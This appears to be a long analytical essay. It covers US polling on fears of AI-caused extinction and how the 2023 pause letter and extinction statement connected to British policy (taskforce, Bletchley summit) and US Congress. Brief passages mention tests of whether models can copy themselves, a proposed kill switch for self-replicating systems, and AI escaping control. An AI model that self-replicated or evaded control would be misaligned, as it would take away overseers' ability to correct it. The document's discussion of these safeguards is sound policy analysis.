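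In the Google figures that Ryazanov and colleagues reproduce, searches for AI rose sharply just after ChatGPT appeared, and the number of news articles followed much the same curve. Searches about existential risk rose in the spring of 2023 and fell later in the year.

Existential risk remained a small part of press coverage of AI risks. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), which sorted world news coverage of AI risks by type, puts existential risks at 6.7 per cent of the coverage in North America and 9 per cent in Europe. In North America, societal risks accounted for 50.9 per cent and legal and rights-related risks for 32.9 per cent. An article could apparently fall into more than one category.

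### Polls before and after

Suppose a pollster asks Americans how worried they are about AI in mid-April 2023 and again in early June, before and after Hinton's resignation, Altman's testimony and the extinction statement. If worry rises sharply, nobody can tell how much each event contributed. No change would be more informative, because it would mean that the events of those weeks had little combined effect, unless some raised worry and others lowered it by a similar amount.

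In April, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults how much they worried in daily life about the negative effects of AI. It put the same question to 2,407 adults on 2 and 3 June, starting three days after CAIS published its statement, and adjusted both samples to match the national population. The share who worried only a little or not at all was 72 per cent in April and 68 per cent in June. Rethink Priorities calculated that a randomly chosen June respondent had a 52 per cent chance of being more worried than an April one, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. This difference may well be noise. The polls are the best evidence on this point, and they suggest that six weeks of headlines had little effect on everyday worry. The headlines may still have changed beliefs about extinction, but these are harder to compare because the two polls measured them in different ways.

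The pause letter has no such pair of polls, since the April poll came about three weeks after the news broke. A Monmouth University poll from January 2023 is a poor substitute, because its sampling and wording were different (it described AI as computers that can "think for themselves"). In that poll, 55 per cent favoured a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and only 9 per cent expected AI to do more good than harm. When Rethink Priorities asked nearly the same question about regulation in April, 70 per cent were in favour, and 48 per cent expected more good than harm. The differences in sampling and wording explain both changes better than GPT-4 and the letter do, since Americans would otherwise have had to become much keener on regulating AI and much more optimistic about it within three months.

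### What Americans thought in 2023

CAIS presented its statement as an affirmation of "growing public sentiment" and cited a recent poll in which 61 per cent of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future. The figure matches Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, say 61% of Americans* (2023), a report on a Reuters/Ipsos poll that came out on 17 May, thirteen days before the statement. The poll therefore cannot measure the statement's effect, and a single poll cannot show that sentiment was growing. CAIS's wording followed the Reuters headline, but the report describes the milder belief that AI *could* threaten civilisation.

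The level of concern a poll finds depends on how the pollster asks. In YouGov's large April poll, 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. People on social media and in the press complained that earlier questions had primed the respondents, so YouGov changed the order in a second poll of 1,000 citizens between 7 and 11 April, and got 46 per cent again. YouGov also asked the second group about eight other possible causes. AI came fifth, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66 per cent each), a pandemic (53) and climate change (52), and just ahead of an act of God (42). Only 43 per cent were concerned about human extinction in general, which suggests that people worry more when a question names a particular cause.

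Only 4 per cent of respondents to the April poll by Rethink Priorities chose AI when they had to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction, while 42 per cent chose nuclear war. So nearly half the public would express concern about extinction from AI when a pollster raised it, but very few thought it the most likely cause.

Each poll found majority support for a pause. In YouGov's first poll, 69 per cent were in favour and 13 per cent opposed. Its second poll tested three wordings and found between 57 and 61 per cent in favour; the wording that included critics' arguments drew no less support than the others. Rethink Priorities, which told respondents that some technology leaders disagreed with the letter, found 51 per cent in favour and 25 per cent against. But the pause described in these polls applied to other people's work and required no sacrifice from respondents, and most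 people gave little thought to the laboratories' products.

In a June survey by Rethink Priorities, 59 per cent of respondents agreed with the extinction statement and 26 per cent disagreed. The survey showed them the statement, so these figures measure their reaction to it, not how many had already heard of it. Rethink Priorities also asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The average answer was 26 per cent, but a minority of very high estimates raised it. The median was 15 per cent, and the most common answer was about 1 per cent. In a follow-up on why people disagreed with the statement, the most common reason was that other problems mattered more. The second most common, at 23.4 per cent, was outright rejection of the idea that AI would cause extinction.

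Advocacy groups soon commissioned polls of their own. The Benton Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* (2023) reports that 83 per cent of voters believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe and that 72 per cent wanted to slow AI down. YouGov did the fieldwork for the poll's sponsor, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution. When the same sponsor asked about a legally enforced pause on advanced research, support was 49 per cent, according to a roundup by the research group AI Impacts. AI Impacts also warned that several other pollsters in this field, including Rethink Priorities, might have agendas.

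### Concern from 2024 to 2026

YouGov's repeated question about AI ending the human race provides the most useful series on the subject. Concern fell from 46 per cent in April 2023 to 36 per cent around the end of November 2024, according to MarketingProfs. YouGov reported 37 per cent in March 2025 and 43 per cent that June. The polls had about 1,100 respondents and a margin of error of around four points, so the fall is clearly real, but the June 2025 figure may be no different from the April 2023 one. Any effect the two texts had on public concern in 2023 did not last, and the later recovery had more recent causes.

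Concern was high again in 2026. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* found that 52 per cent of voters polled between 28 February and 2 March were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, and eight in ten were that concerned about AI eroding trust in what they see and hear. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 70 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56 per cent in April 2025.

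The firm Public First polled 2,064 adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, just after warnings by Anthropic employees and a call from Dario Amodei to slow development had made headlines. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. Politico added these figures together, and Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reported the total, although two in five of the people it counted had chosen only "moderate". A pause was favoured by 48 per cent and opposed by 31 per cent, compared with 57 and 22 per cent in April 2023, when YouGov used its plainest wording. Politico's question had no six-month limit, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but they provide no evidence that public support for the pause demanded in FLI's letter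 had grown.

Fears of extinction differed little by political party in that poll. Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports an AP-NORC survey in which about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. About as many wanted the government to protect the workforce.

Concern on this scale has not made AI a leading issue for voters. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports that 44 per cent of registered voters call AI very important to their vote. It ranks eleventh of sixteen issues, just below abortion and gun policy and forty points below the economy. The share is 54 per cent among those who back Democratic candidates and 34 per cent among those who back Republicans. These figures cover all concerns about AI, including jobs, so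 the share for whom extinction is a voting issue must be smaller. Fear of extinction from AI remains common but low in priority, as it was in 2023. Voters feel much more strongly about data centres near their homes, with 61 per cent disliking political leaders who support them in their area and 8 per cent liking such leaders.

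## Britain, from the March 2023 white paper to the Bletchley summit

Extinction from AI never became a leading concern for voters, but a government can change its policy on a technical subject without public pressure because a few ministers and advisers make most of the decisions. In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's government treated existential risk from AI as a remote possibility that officials should monitor. By November it had hosted an international summit on the dangers of the most advanced models, and several people connected with the pause letter and the extinction statement had gained posts, partnerships or invitations. Britain therefore offers the strongest case for a link between the two documents and policy. That case depends heavily on dates, since the government took some of the important steps before CAIS published the extinction statement.

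### The white paper of 29 March

Ministers presented the UK Government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper, or formal statement of intended policy, to Parliament on 29 March. FLI's pause letter reached the news the same day, so officials had finished the white paper before they could respond to the letter.

Michelle Donelan, the science and technology secretary, wrote in the white paper's foreword that the government did not at first intend to legislate, because acting too early could place undue burdens on businesses. Existing regulators would instead apply five principles, including safety, fairness and transparency, to the uses of AI in their own fields. The government ruled out a new AI regulator, whereas FLI was asking for new authorities dedicated to AI. Ministers wanted Britain to be the best place in the world to build, test and use AI, and one of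 their main reasons for regulating it was that people would not adopt a technology they distrusted.

The white paper mentions existential risk in a box about comparing different kinds of risk. Many dangers from AI fall outside any one regulator's remit, so the government planned a central unit to identify, rank and monitor them. The unit would also monitor "high impact but low probability" risks, such as biosecurity and existential risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. In the same box, the government explained that its approach meant tolerating some risk instead of intervening in every case.

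This brief mention pleased researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, one of whom called it encouraging and looked forward to advising the government on the new unit. Britain already had academics who worked on existential risk and expected officials to consult them. Neither FLI nor CAIS introduced the British government to the idea of existential risk, although either might have persuaded ministers to give it a higher priority.

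### April: £100 million and an essay

In April the government committed an initial £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce. Developers train foundation models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, on very large amounts of data and can then adapt them to many tasks. Two months later, ministers said the taskforce would seize the opportunities of these models and make them safer.

That month, Donelan's department also gained its first specialist in the most advanced models, Nitarshan Rajkumar. Donelan had recruited him, and he put his doctorate on hold to join the civil service.

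In mid-April, Ian Hogarth, who had signed the pause letter, published an essay in the Financial Times headlined "We must slow down the race to God-like AI". According to Al-Sibai's *Machine Learning Investor Warns AI Is Becoming Like a God*, Hogarth recalled a machine-learning researcher telling him that the world was now on the brink of AGI. Hogarth described AI companies as "running towards a finish line" without understanding what lay beyond it.

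Hogarth's career made it hard for ministers who wanted a larger technology industry to dismiss him as its enemy. He had studied machine learning at Cambridge, co-founded the concert-listings company Songkick and the venture-capital firm Plural, and, according to Tech Monitor, invested in more than 50 AI start-ups. Since 2018 he had also co-written the annual *State of AI* report. ITPro's *Who is Ian Hogarth, the UK’s new leader for AI safety?* notes that the 2022 edition already described Britain as "taking the lead" on AI risk. The same edition predicted that investors and donors would put more than $100 million into organisations dedicated to alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend. Hogarth was therefore interested in the subject before FLI called for a pause, and officials could learn much more about his views from his essay than from his signature.

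### The Downing Street meeting of 24 May

Sunak and Chloe Smith, then the technology secretary, met Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei at 10 Downing Street on 24 May. According to the joint statement that followed, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", as well as safety measures, voluntary steps that the laboratories were considering, and international cooperation. The three chief executives agreed to work closely with the new taskforce.

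Silicon UK's *Downing Street Acknowledges ‘Existential’ Risk Of AI* called this the first time that Sunak had publicly acknowledged such a threat. Eight weeks earlier, the white paper had mentioned the risk as an example in a box, and now Sunak was discussing it with the heads of the three laboratories most likely to create it. Much of the joint statement still concerned the benefits of AI, however, and Sunak praised the white paper's flexible approach to regulation.

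The meeting took place six days before CAIS published the extinction statement, so publicity for the statement cannot have caused it. The pause letter had been in the news for eight weeks and could have contributed, but the government did not mention it in the joint statement. The three visitors also did not need an open letter to get an appointment, because they ran the companies behind the most advanced chatbots, and one of them, Google DeepMind, had its headquarters in London.

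CAIS was collecting signatures privately before 30 May, and all three men signed. They may already have agreed to the extinction statement when they met Sunak a week before it was published, in which case he heard the same warning from them in person. On that reading, the meeting and the statement both resulted from the decision of several company heads to speak openly about extreme risks, and neither led to the other.

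A later account is further evidence against crediting the extinction statement with the summit. *Ground zero for AI safety* (Perrigo, 2025) reports that at the May meeting Sunak invited the three chief executives to a summit on AI safety and persuaded them to give his government access to new models before release. If so, the government was planning the summit at least six days before CAIS published the extinction statement. But Perrigo was writing about twenty months later, and people recalling a busy period often conflate separate events. The joint statement from the meeting mentions neither the invitation nor the promise of access, though officials may have been holding both back for a later announcement.

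Two days after that meeting, Sunak saw Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company, Alphabet. The UK Government's *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai* (2023) records that they discussed growth opportunities in the technology industry and Britain's ambition to be a science superpower. Sunak was still pursuing the aims of the March white paper alongside his new interest in safety.

### Sunak's reply and the June announcements

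Sunak responded to the extinction statement almost at once. He said that people would be concerned by reports that AI posed risks like those of pandemics or nuclear war, and he wanted to reassure them that the government was looking "very carefully" into it. He pointed to his talks with the companies the week before and promised to raise the subject on his coming visit to the United States. His response is the most direct evidence from that spring linking the statement to a head of government, because he repeated the comparison that CAIS had drawn. It shows that the statement got his attention and obliged him to respond, though he did so by describing work he had already begun.

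On 7 June, while visiting Washington, Sunak announced that Britain would host a global summit on AI safety. Commentators soon connected the announcement with the warning. A contributor to the media-law blog Inforrm thought that claims of an existential threat seemed to have "jolted" him into action and that he was moving away from his earlier enthusiasm for technology. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023), published on the eve of the summit, described policymakers in June as "in a state of panic" after hundreds of scientists and executives signed the warning.

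These writers inferred a cause from the order in which the events became public, but Perrigo's account of the invitation in May suggests that they happened in a different order. The evidence better fits a smaller role for the statement. Even if Sunak had already decided to hold a summit, he still had to justify it to colleagues, journalists and foreign governments, and a week-old warning from Turing laureates and company heads made that much easier. If he was still hesitating, the warning could also have persuaded him to go ahead, but only his advisers or his papers could show whether he was.

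After the announcement, Sunak said in a speech at London Tech Week on 12 June that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had promised his government "early or priority access" to their models for safety research. Six days later he named the head of the taskforce.

The UK Government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* explains that Hogarth would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. Ministers gave him the same freedom to make quick decisions as the Vaccine Taskforce, which had secured Covid vaccines for Britain. His main task in the coming months would be safety research to prepare for the summit. To limit conflicts of interest, he agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them.

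Hogarth used the announcement to recruit specialists. He called AI safety under-resourced, pointed out that companies trying to build AGI had raised more than $20 billion in total, and cited the extinction statement. UKTN's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to chair AI taskforce* (2023) also quoted the statement to explain why the government wanted the taskforce. Both used it to establish quickly that the risk was a serious subject, as CAIS had intended.

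The appointment also suggests that support for a slowdown was within the Overton window, the range of positions people can voice in public or in government without losing standing. Hogarth had signed the pause letter and called for a slowdown in a national newspaper, yet about two months after his essay he was working for the prime minister. There is no evidence that either step won him the job, and his knowledge of the industry already made him a plausible candidate, but neither step disqualified him. A minister who considered the pause letter disreputable would probably have chosen someone else.

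Tech Monitor reported that the chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, thought productivity gains from AI might pay for tax cuts before the next election, and that the health secretary, Steve Barclay, hoped it would help the National Health Service do more without extra staff. These ambitions help explain why Hogarth's appointment brought no move towards a pause. The government wanted specialists to make AI safe enough to use widely.

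### Signatories inside the taskforce

The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) took that name on 7 September, when it published its first progress report. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Hogarth wrote that when he arrived in June, a department of about 1,500 civil servants employed one researcher with experience of such models, Rajkumar, who had three years of it. Eleven weeks later, the taskforce's researchers had more than 50 years of experience between them.

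Several of the people and organisations that Hogarth brought in had close ties to the two texts:

- Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both and advised FLI on its letter, joined the advisory board.
- David Krueger, who had suggested a one-sentence statement, worked with the taskforce on its research programme before the summit.
- CAIS became one of its first partners, with Dan Hendrycks and his team helping it to work with the wider scientific community.
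- The taskforce also hired at least one researcher with experience at CAIS.

All of this was policy access, but its connection to the statements is harder to establish. Hogarth needed specialists in the risks of advanced models. The field was small, and many of its best-known members had signed one text or the other. Suppose that 80 of the 100 leading safety researchers had signed. A government that picked ten of the 100 at random would get eight signatories on average, even if it had never heard of either text. Bengio's case is particularly weak evidence that signing led to access, since he is one of the most cited computer scientists in the world and would have been on any list of possible advisers.

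The case for CAIS is stronger, because it was a young organisation with a small public profile until the extinction statement put it on front pages. The taskforce asked it to "interface with and enable the broader scientific community", and CAIS had just brought hundreds of scientists together to sign a one-sentence statement. Its technical research gave Hogarth other reasons to choose it, but the statement was its best-known work at the time.

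Most of the other partners and advisers had no obvious connection with the two campaigns. ARC Evals tested whether models could copy themselves and adapt without human help, and had already examined systems for OpenAI and Anthropic. Trail of Bits, a security company, was to study the links between advanced AI and cyberattacks. Two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project joined on secondment to develop tests of models' social effects. Yarin Gal, a machine-learning professor at Oxford, became research director. The advisory board's seven initial members included the chair of the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges and three senior national-security officials, one of whom was the director of GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency.

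The progress report also shows which arguments worked best inside government. Hogarth warned that a model good at writing software could increase the threat of cyberattacks, and that one good at biology could increase the threat of biological attacks. He argued that a neutral body had to test for these dangers, because companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework". He did not use the word "extinction". Both researchers who feared the loss of human control and intelligence officers who thought that fear absurd could help with this work.

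Hogarth gave Rajkumar much of the credit for Britain's spending on AI safety, writing that Rajkumar had "materially influenced" many of the government's efforts. Rajkumar joined in April, so he had several weeks to make the case from inside government before CAIS published anything. Press reports, including one in Politico, attributed more influence to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and includes many people who worry about existential risk. Donor-funded policy networks are a rival explanation for the signatories' access. The government denied that any movement steered its policy, but ministers would probably have denied it even if the reports were right.

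### The weeks before the summit

On 19 October, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* that Sunak was pressing other governments to endorse the warning too, by describing AI at the summit as capable of "catastrophic harm".

A week later, Sunak quoted the extinction statement in full in a speech at the Royal Society in London, attributing it to hundreds of the world's leading AI experts. A prime minister's use of an advocacy group's text as evidence is the strongest sign that CAIS's sentence had entered official thinking. But he cited it in support of the most extreme and unlikely danger he described, and told his listeners that they need not lose sleep over that danger now. The government had also called existential risk improbable in the March white paper. Its estimate of the probability seems to have changed very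 little by October, but it now thought the risk deserved more effort.

In the same speech Sunak said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". The New Statesman saw this as a strategy to attract the European headquarters of large AI companies through light regulation and government investment, while the summit established Britain as a world leader on AI rules. Sunak could quote the CAIS sentence without contradicting this policy, unlike FLI's call for a moratorium.

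The preparations did not go smoothly. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, written for the Institute for Government, a British think tank, Gill mentioned criticism of a narrow guest list and a "doom-laden" focus, but gave Sunak credit for trying to lead.

### Bletchley Park, 1 and 2 November

The government chose Bletchley Park because Alan Turing and other codebreakers had worked there in the Second World War, using some of the first modern computing machines. Perrigo (2023), in *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, counted delegates from 27 governments, apparently excluding the British hosts. The delegates included the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, and representatives of China, whose presence was controversial in Britain. Gill's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* reports that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European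 Commission, also attended, and GZERO Media's *OK, Doomer* (2023) adds the United Nations secretary-general, António Guterres.

Altman, Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman represented their companies at the summit. Elon Musk, the pause letter's best-known signatory, also attended, and Sunak interviewed him on stage in London afterwards. Musk told reporters at the summit that he wanted an independent referee who could observe the leading companies and sound the alarm. This was much closer to the letter's demand for outside oversight than to its demand for a halt.

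Some AI safety advocates protested at the gate of the summit while others attended it. A small group from Pause AI, which campaigns for a halt to training anything more powerful than GPT-4, stood outside with banners. The attendees included Max Tegmark of FLI and Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the think tank that FLI had helped to fund that year. Connor Leahy, the head of the AI safety company Conjecture, who had long spoken publicly about existential threats, also attended. He told Perrigo that policy does not get made at such events, but that "the groundwork gets laid" there.

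Delegates discussed a pause. Perrigo wrote that many people in the industry had dismissed FLI's letter as unenforceable, but some delegates thought the summit was moving towards an international framework in which governments could enforce one. Suleyman, who had signed the extinction statement, opposed a pause on the next generation of models. He saw no evidence that models the size of GPT-4 presented any significant catastrophic harm, but he expected developers to make them up to a thousand times larger within three or four years. He thought the industry would have to consider a pause very seriously at some point in the next five years.

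Some civil-society delegates complained that the organisers had invited too few people like them and had let companies set the tone. At a reception on the eve of the summit, Donelan had told technology executives that the biggest risk was missing out on AI's opportunities. She argued that frightening people too much would keep the technology out of hospitals and transport.

### The Bletchley Declaration

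The government published the Bletchley Declaration on the first day. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States, China and India, signed it, as did the European Union. The signatories recognised a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most significant capabilities of frontier AI models. They named cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as particular concerns. They affirmed that developers of powerful systems are responsible for making them safe, and committed to working internationally to identify and reduce the risks.

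Sunak had obtained the wording he had asked for in October. This was a considerable advance for people who worked on extreme risks, because governments that agreed on little else had jointly accepted that the most capable models might cause catastrophic harm. FLI and CAIS had argued for months that officials should take this possibility seriously.

Still, the countries endorsed a weaker warning than the signatories of the extinction statement had. "Catastrophic" covers events far smaller than the end of humanity, such as an engineered disease that kills many thousands of people, and the declaration uses neither "extinction" nor "existential". It also covers nearer harms such as bias and threats to privacy. Amba Kak, the executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, welcomed their inclusion and thought the organisers had widened the agenda late. The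 broad wording helped to bring in so many governments, much as CAIS had won signatures by naming no remedy, and it left each government free to decide what to do next. The delegates did not try to agree on enforceable rules.

### Testing, the institute and Bengio's report

On the second day Sunak announced that AI companies had agreed to give governments early access to new models to test them for danger before release. According to Quartz, he said the agreements showed "both the political will and the capability to control this technology".

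Perrigo found few details behind the announcement. Sunak did not explain how the new agreement differed from the early or priority access that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had promised Britain in June, or say what kind of access governments would get. A tester with a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves, can examine its inner workings and retrain it to see what it might do without its safeguards. A tester who can only send the model questions and read its answers may miss abilities that the right question would have revealed. The agreement was also voluntary, so no law obliged the companies to delay a release if a test went badly. It therefore fell well short of the outside audits that FLI's letter had requested.

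On the same day, the UK Government turned the taskforce into a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute. The government described it as the first of its kind in the world, although Harris had announced an American AI safety institute the day before. Hogarth stayed on as chair, and the taskforce's advisory board, which included Bengio, continued to advise the new body. Access that had begun as a temporary arrangement before a summit thus became part of the British state.

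Sunak also announced that Bengio would lead an international group of experts to report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. Quartz compared the planned panel to the one the United Nations relies on to assess climate change. Bengio's group was meant to establish what scientists agreed on, so that governments would no longer have to choose between rival experts. It published an interim report in May 2024 and the first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025.

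Bengio had taken a side by signing the letter and the statement, and readers could weigh his support against the fact that Yann LeCun had signed neither. As chair, he had to set out the evidence for a group of governments and include the views of scientists who disagreed with him. The British government evidently did not think his signatures made him unfit for the role, though some critics of the extinction statement might have. It trusted him in large part because of the scientific reputation he had before either campaign.

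## How the statements were used in Washington, Brussels and the United Nations

A British prime minister with a majority in Parliament can set up a taskforce within weeks, but a bill in the United States must pass committees and both chambers of Congress, whose members rely on small staffs that handle dozens of subjects. Anyone who wanted Congress to act on extreme risks from AI therefore had to explain the subject to many busy people, most of whom had never studied it. The extinction statement suited this work because an advocate could recite it in ten seconds and then point to its signatories.

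### Fifty to seventy meetings in Congress

Akash Wasil, who had helped draft the statement at CAIS, spent May and June 2023 visiting congressional offices. He was also working on CAIS's reply to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency that had asked for comments on how to hold AI developers accountable. He had been sketching a licensing system for the most advanced models and wanted to know how policymakers would react to it. He first consulted ten to twenty people who worked on AI governance, as Akash and hath recount in their dialogue. The vast majority had never spoken to a congressional staffer. Several encouraged him, but one fairly prominent person told him not to go. Evidently, some people in the field were still wary of speaking to outsiders after the pause letter. The trip was his idea, and CAIS approved it. Rumours later spread that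 he had acted unilaterally, which he denies, and he wishes he had written down his reasoning beforehand.

Wasil got his meetings largely by cold email. He wrote to staffers who handled technology policy, said he worked at CAIS, described the organisation in a line or two and mentioned the NTIA reply. His pitch did not include the extinction statement, which CAIS had not yet published when he arrived in Washington. He had 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff, and he doubts he could have had as many on any other subject. Staffers were desperate to catch up on AI, and few people were offering to teach them. The statement may have helped his later emails by making CAIS better known, but he does not claim that it did.

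Wasil used the statement during his meetings with staffers. He usually began by introducing himself and CAIS. In meetings after 30 May, he then cited the statement, explained that he worked on global security risks from advanced AI, outlined his ideas for the NTIA and stopped for questions. Some staffers asked more about extinction, while others asked about deepfakes or how to regulate without stifling innovation or losing to China. Many wanted to know what a large language model was. He had expected ridicule but met very little. A few staffers told him they already worried about something like Skynet, the hostile machine in the *Terminator* films.

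Very few offices planned to do anything about the risk of extinction. About one in ten told Wasil that its member was keenly interested and was thinking of introducing a bill or taking a leading role on someone else's. That is five to seven offices if every meeting was with a different one. Many staffers seemed sincerely concerned about extinction and were glad that somebody was working on it, but did not expect their own member to take it up. Wasil counted about four members, three Democrats and one Republican, who cared a great deal about the risk and were well placed to move legislation.

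Staffers often asked whether he had a draft bill. He had none, and the statement did not help because it proposes no measures. He rarely made the loss of human control his main point and instead listed it among other dangers, so he was using a sentence about extinction to open a conversation that was mostly about other threats. If he did it again, he would give loss of control more emphasis.

Wasil is cautious about how well the trip went, because staffers are supposed to be kind to visitors and would not have told him he had wasted their time. He gave more weight to what they did afterwards. Some sent him work their offices were drafting, some introduced him to colleagues, and a few introduced him to members of Congress, two in total. He thinks most of the trip's value came from finding sympathetic staffers. He later put several of them in touch with Thomas Larsen, who was founding the Center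 for AI Policy (CAIP) to lobby for safety legislation.

Nobody else has confirmed these figures, and Wasil gave his account several months later, after the government had begun to act on AI. He was also judging a sentence he had helped to write, which he thinks did over a hundred times more good than many of his other projects. He does not compare the meetings he held before 30 May with those he held after, which might have shown whether staffers took him more seriously once he could cite the statement.

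Wasil spoke mostly to legislative assistants and legislative correspondents, who rank below the chief of staff and the legislative director. One commenter on the dialogue, who had tried similar work in Washington in 2018, objected that Wasil had not mentioned committees or their chairs, who largely decide which bills advance. The commenter argued that the least powerful members are the easiest to visit, and that their staff exist partly to make people feel heard. Wasil agreed that committees are important. Jason Green-Lowe, who later ran CAIP, concedes that even the most unwelcome groups can often get a meeting or two with a junior staffer, because turning them away would cause more trouble. The number of meetings is therefore poor evidence of influence. The four well-placed sympathisers are better evidence, though Wasil might have found them even if he had introduced himself differently.

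### Signatories as Senate witnesses

Hearings are a more formal kind of access, and their official records make them easier to check. On 16 May 2023 Gary Marcus, who had signed the pause letter, testified to a Senate subcommittee alongside Sam Altman and Christina Montgomery of IBM. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) shows that the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, put a memorandum from FLI into the record. He entered ten submissions in all for the hearing, including letters from an industry group and from a member of a union at Google's parent company, so the memorandum's inclusion shows only that FLI was among the groups he was willing to hear.

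Blumenthal's opening remarks covered disinformation, housing discrimination, the harassment of women, voice cloning and the loss of huge numbers of jobs, which he called "perhaps the biggest nightmare". He did not mention extinction. During the questions he read out an old remark by Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity, and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Marcus said he supported the spirit of the pause letter more than its literal demand. Altman thought the letter was framed wrongly, and told the senators OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months.

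Ten weeks later, on 25 July, the subcommittee's three witnesses were Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. All three had signed the extinction statement, and Bengio and Russell had also signed the pause letter. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation* (2024) records a marked change in Blumenthal's opening remarks. He now spoke of "potentially even human extinction", a threat that "many more than just the three of you" had mentioned. He wanted a new agency to write rules and fund research into countermeasures against AI systems that escaped control.

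Blumenthal did not name the extinction statement, but he was probably referring to it when he mentioned a warning from many experts, hundreds of whom had signed it two months earlier. Other things could also have changed his mind. He had just read the three witnesses' written testimony, which he said reinforced people's nightmares, and he had repeatedly heard the word "scary" from constituents and others around the country. The timing of the change suggests that the statement mattered but does not prove it.

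Amodei devoted his opening remarks to biological weapons. Anthropic had spent six months studying the question with outside specialists, and he thought there was a substantial risk that within two or three years AI would supply the knowledge most people lacked to carry out large attacks. Bengio said that he and other leading researchers now believed human-level AI could be a few years or decades away, rather than decades or centuries. He asked for licences, independent audits and spending on safety at least equal to global spending on making AI more capable. Russell proposed a compulsory kill switch for any system that broke into other computers or copied itself. He recalled that Alan Turing had warned in 1951 that machines might take control, and compared humanity's response to answering an email from aliens with an out-of-office reply.

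The three asked for measures that a Senate committee could write into a bill. Several of these, such as audits and a body to oversee AI, had also been in FLI's longer programme. None of the three asked for a six-month pause in his opening statement, although two had signed a letter demanding one.

Although the witnesses had been invited to testify about catastrophic risk, the senators then turned to other concerns. Blumenthal first asked about the 2024 election. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, pressed Amodei on Google's stake in Anthropic, which the press had put at $300 million, and warned of a world in which two or three companies became governments unto themselves. Amy Klobuchar asked about faked political videos and scammers who imitate a grandchild's voice. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee complained that the country singer Martina McBride had refreshed a Spotify playlist 13 times before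 it offered her a song by a woman.

Supporters' accounts of the hearing tend to make extinction look like its main subject. *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, selects passages such as Blumenthal's remarks on extinction. FLI's public response was more balanced. In *US Senate Hearing ‘Oversight of AI’*, Aguirre (2023) praised the committee for consulting "thoughtful, leading experts" and named discrimination and disinformation before catastrophic and existential risks. Four months after asking for a halt, FLI was urging Congress to regulate at once and offering five principles for doing so.

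### Schumer's forums and a signatory in the House

Because no single Senate committee is responsible for AI, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, and three other senators formed a Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group to supplement the committees. The group organised three briefings for senators in the summer of 2023. The third was the first classified briefing on AI for the whole Senate. In the autumn the group held nine closed meetings called AI Insight Forums.

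Signatories attended Schumer's forums from the start. Elon Musk, Altman and Bill Gates were at the first, on 13 September. Max Tegmark spoke at the second in October, and in December Bengio and Russell took part in one on risk, alignment and "doomsday scenarios". Senate leaders would hardly have given a meeting that title a year earlier. The December forum is better evidence that respectable opinion had changed than the guest lists are, because Schumer invited more than 150 people in all, including trade unionists, civil-rights advocates, investors and company heads who had signed neither text. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, for example, was at the first forum.

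Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a degree in computer science, was already a member of the House when he signed the extinction statement. In January 2023 he had introduced a resolution, written by ChatGPT, that called on the House to pay attention to AI. In April he joined other members in proposing a law to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons on its own. In June, three weeks after CAIS published the statement, he and two colleagues proposed a national commission on AI. Lieu probably helped the statement's advocates more than they influenced him, because he had taken up AI before the statement was published and his signature gave them a sitting congressman to mention to his colleagues.

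### The White House

Vice-President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic at the White House on 4 May 2023, and President Biden dropped in. Harris told them that they had an ethical, moral and legal responsibility to make their products safe. The pause letter had been in the news for five weeks, but the administration invited the companies that FLI wanted to restrain and not FLI. CAIS did not publish the extinction statement until 26 days after the meeting.

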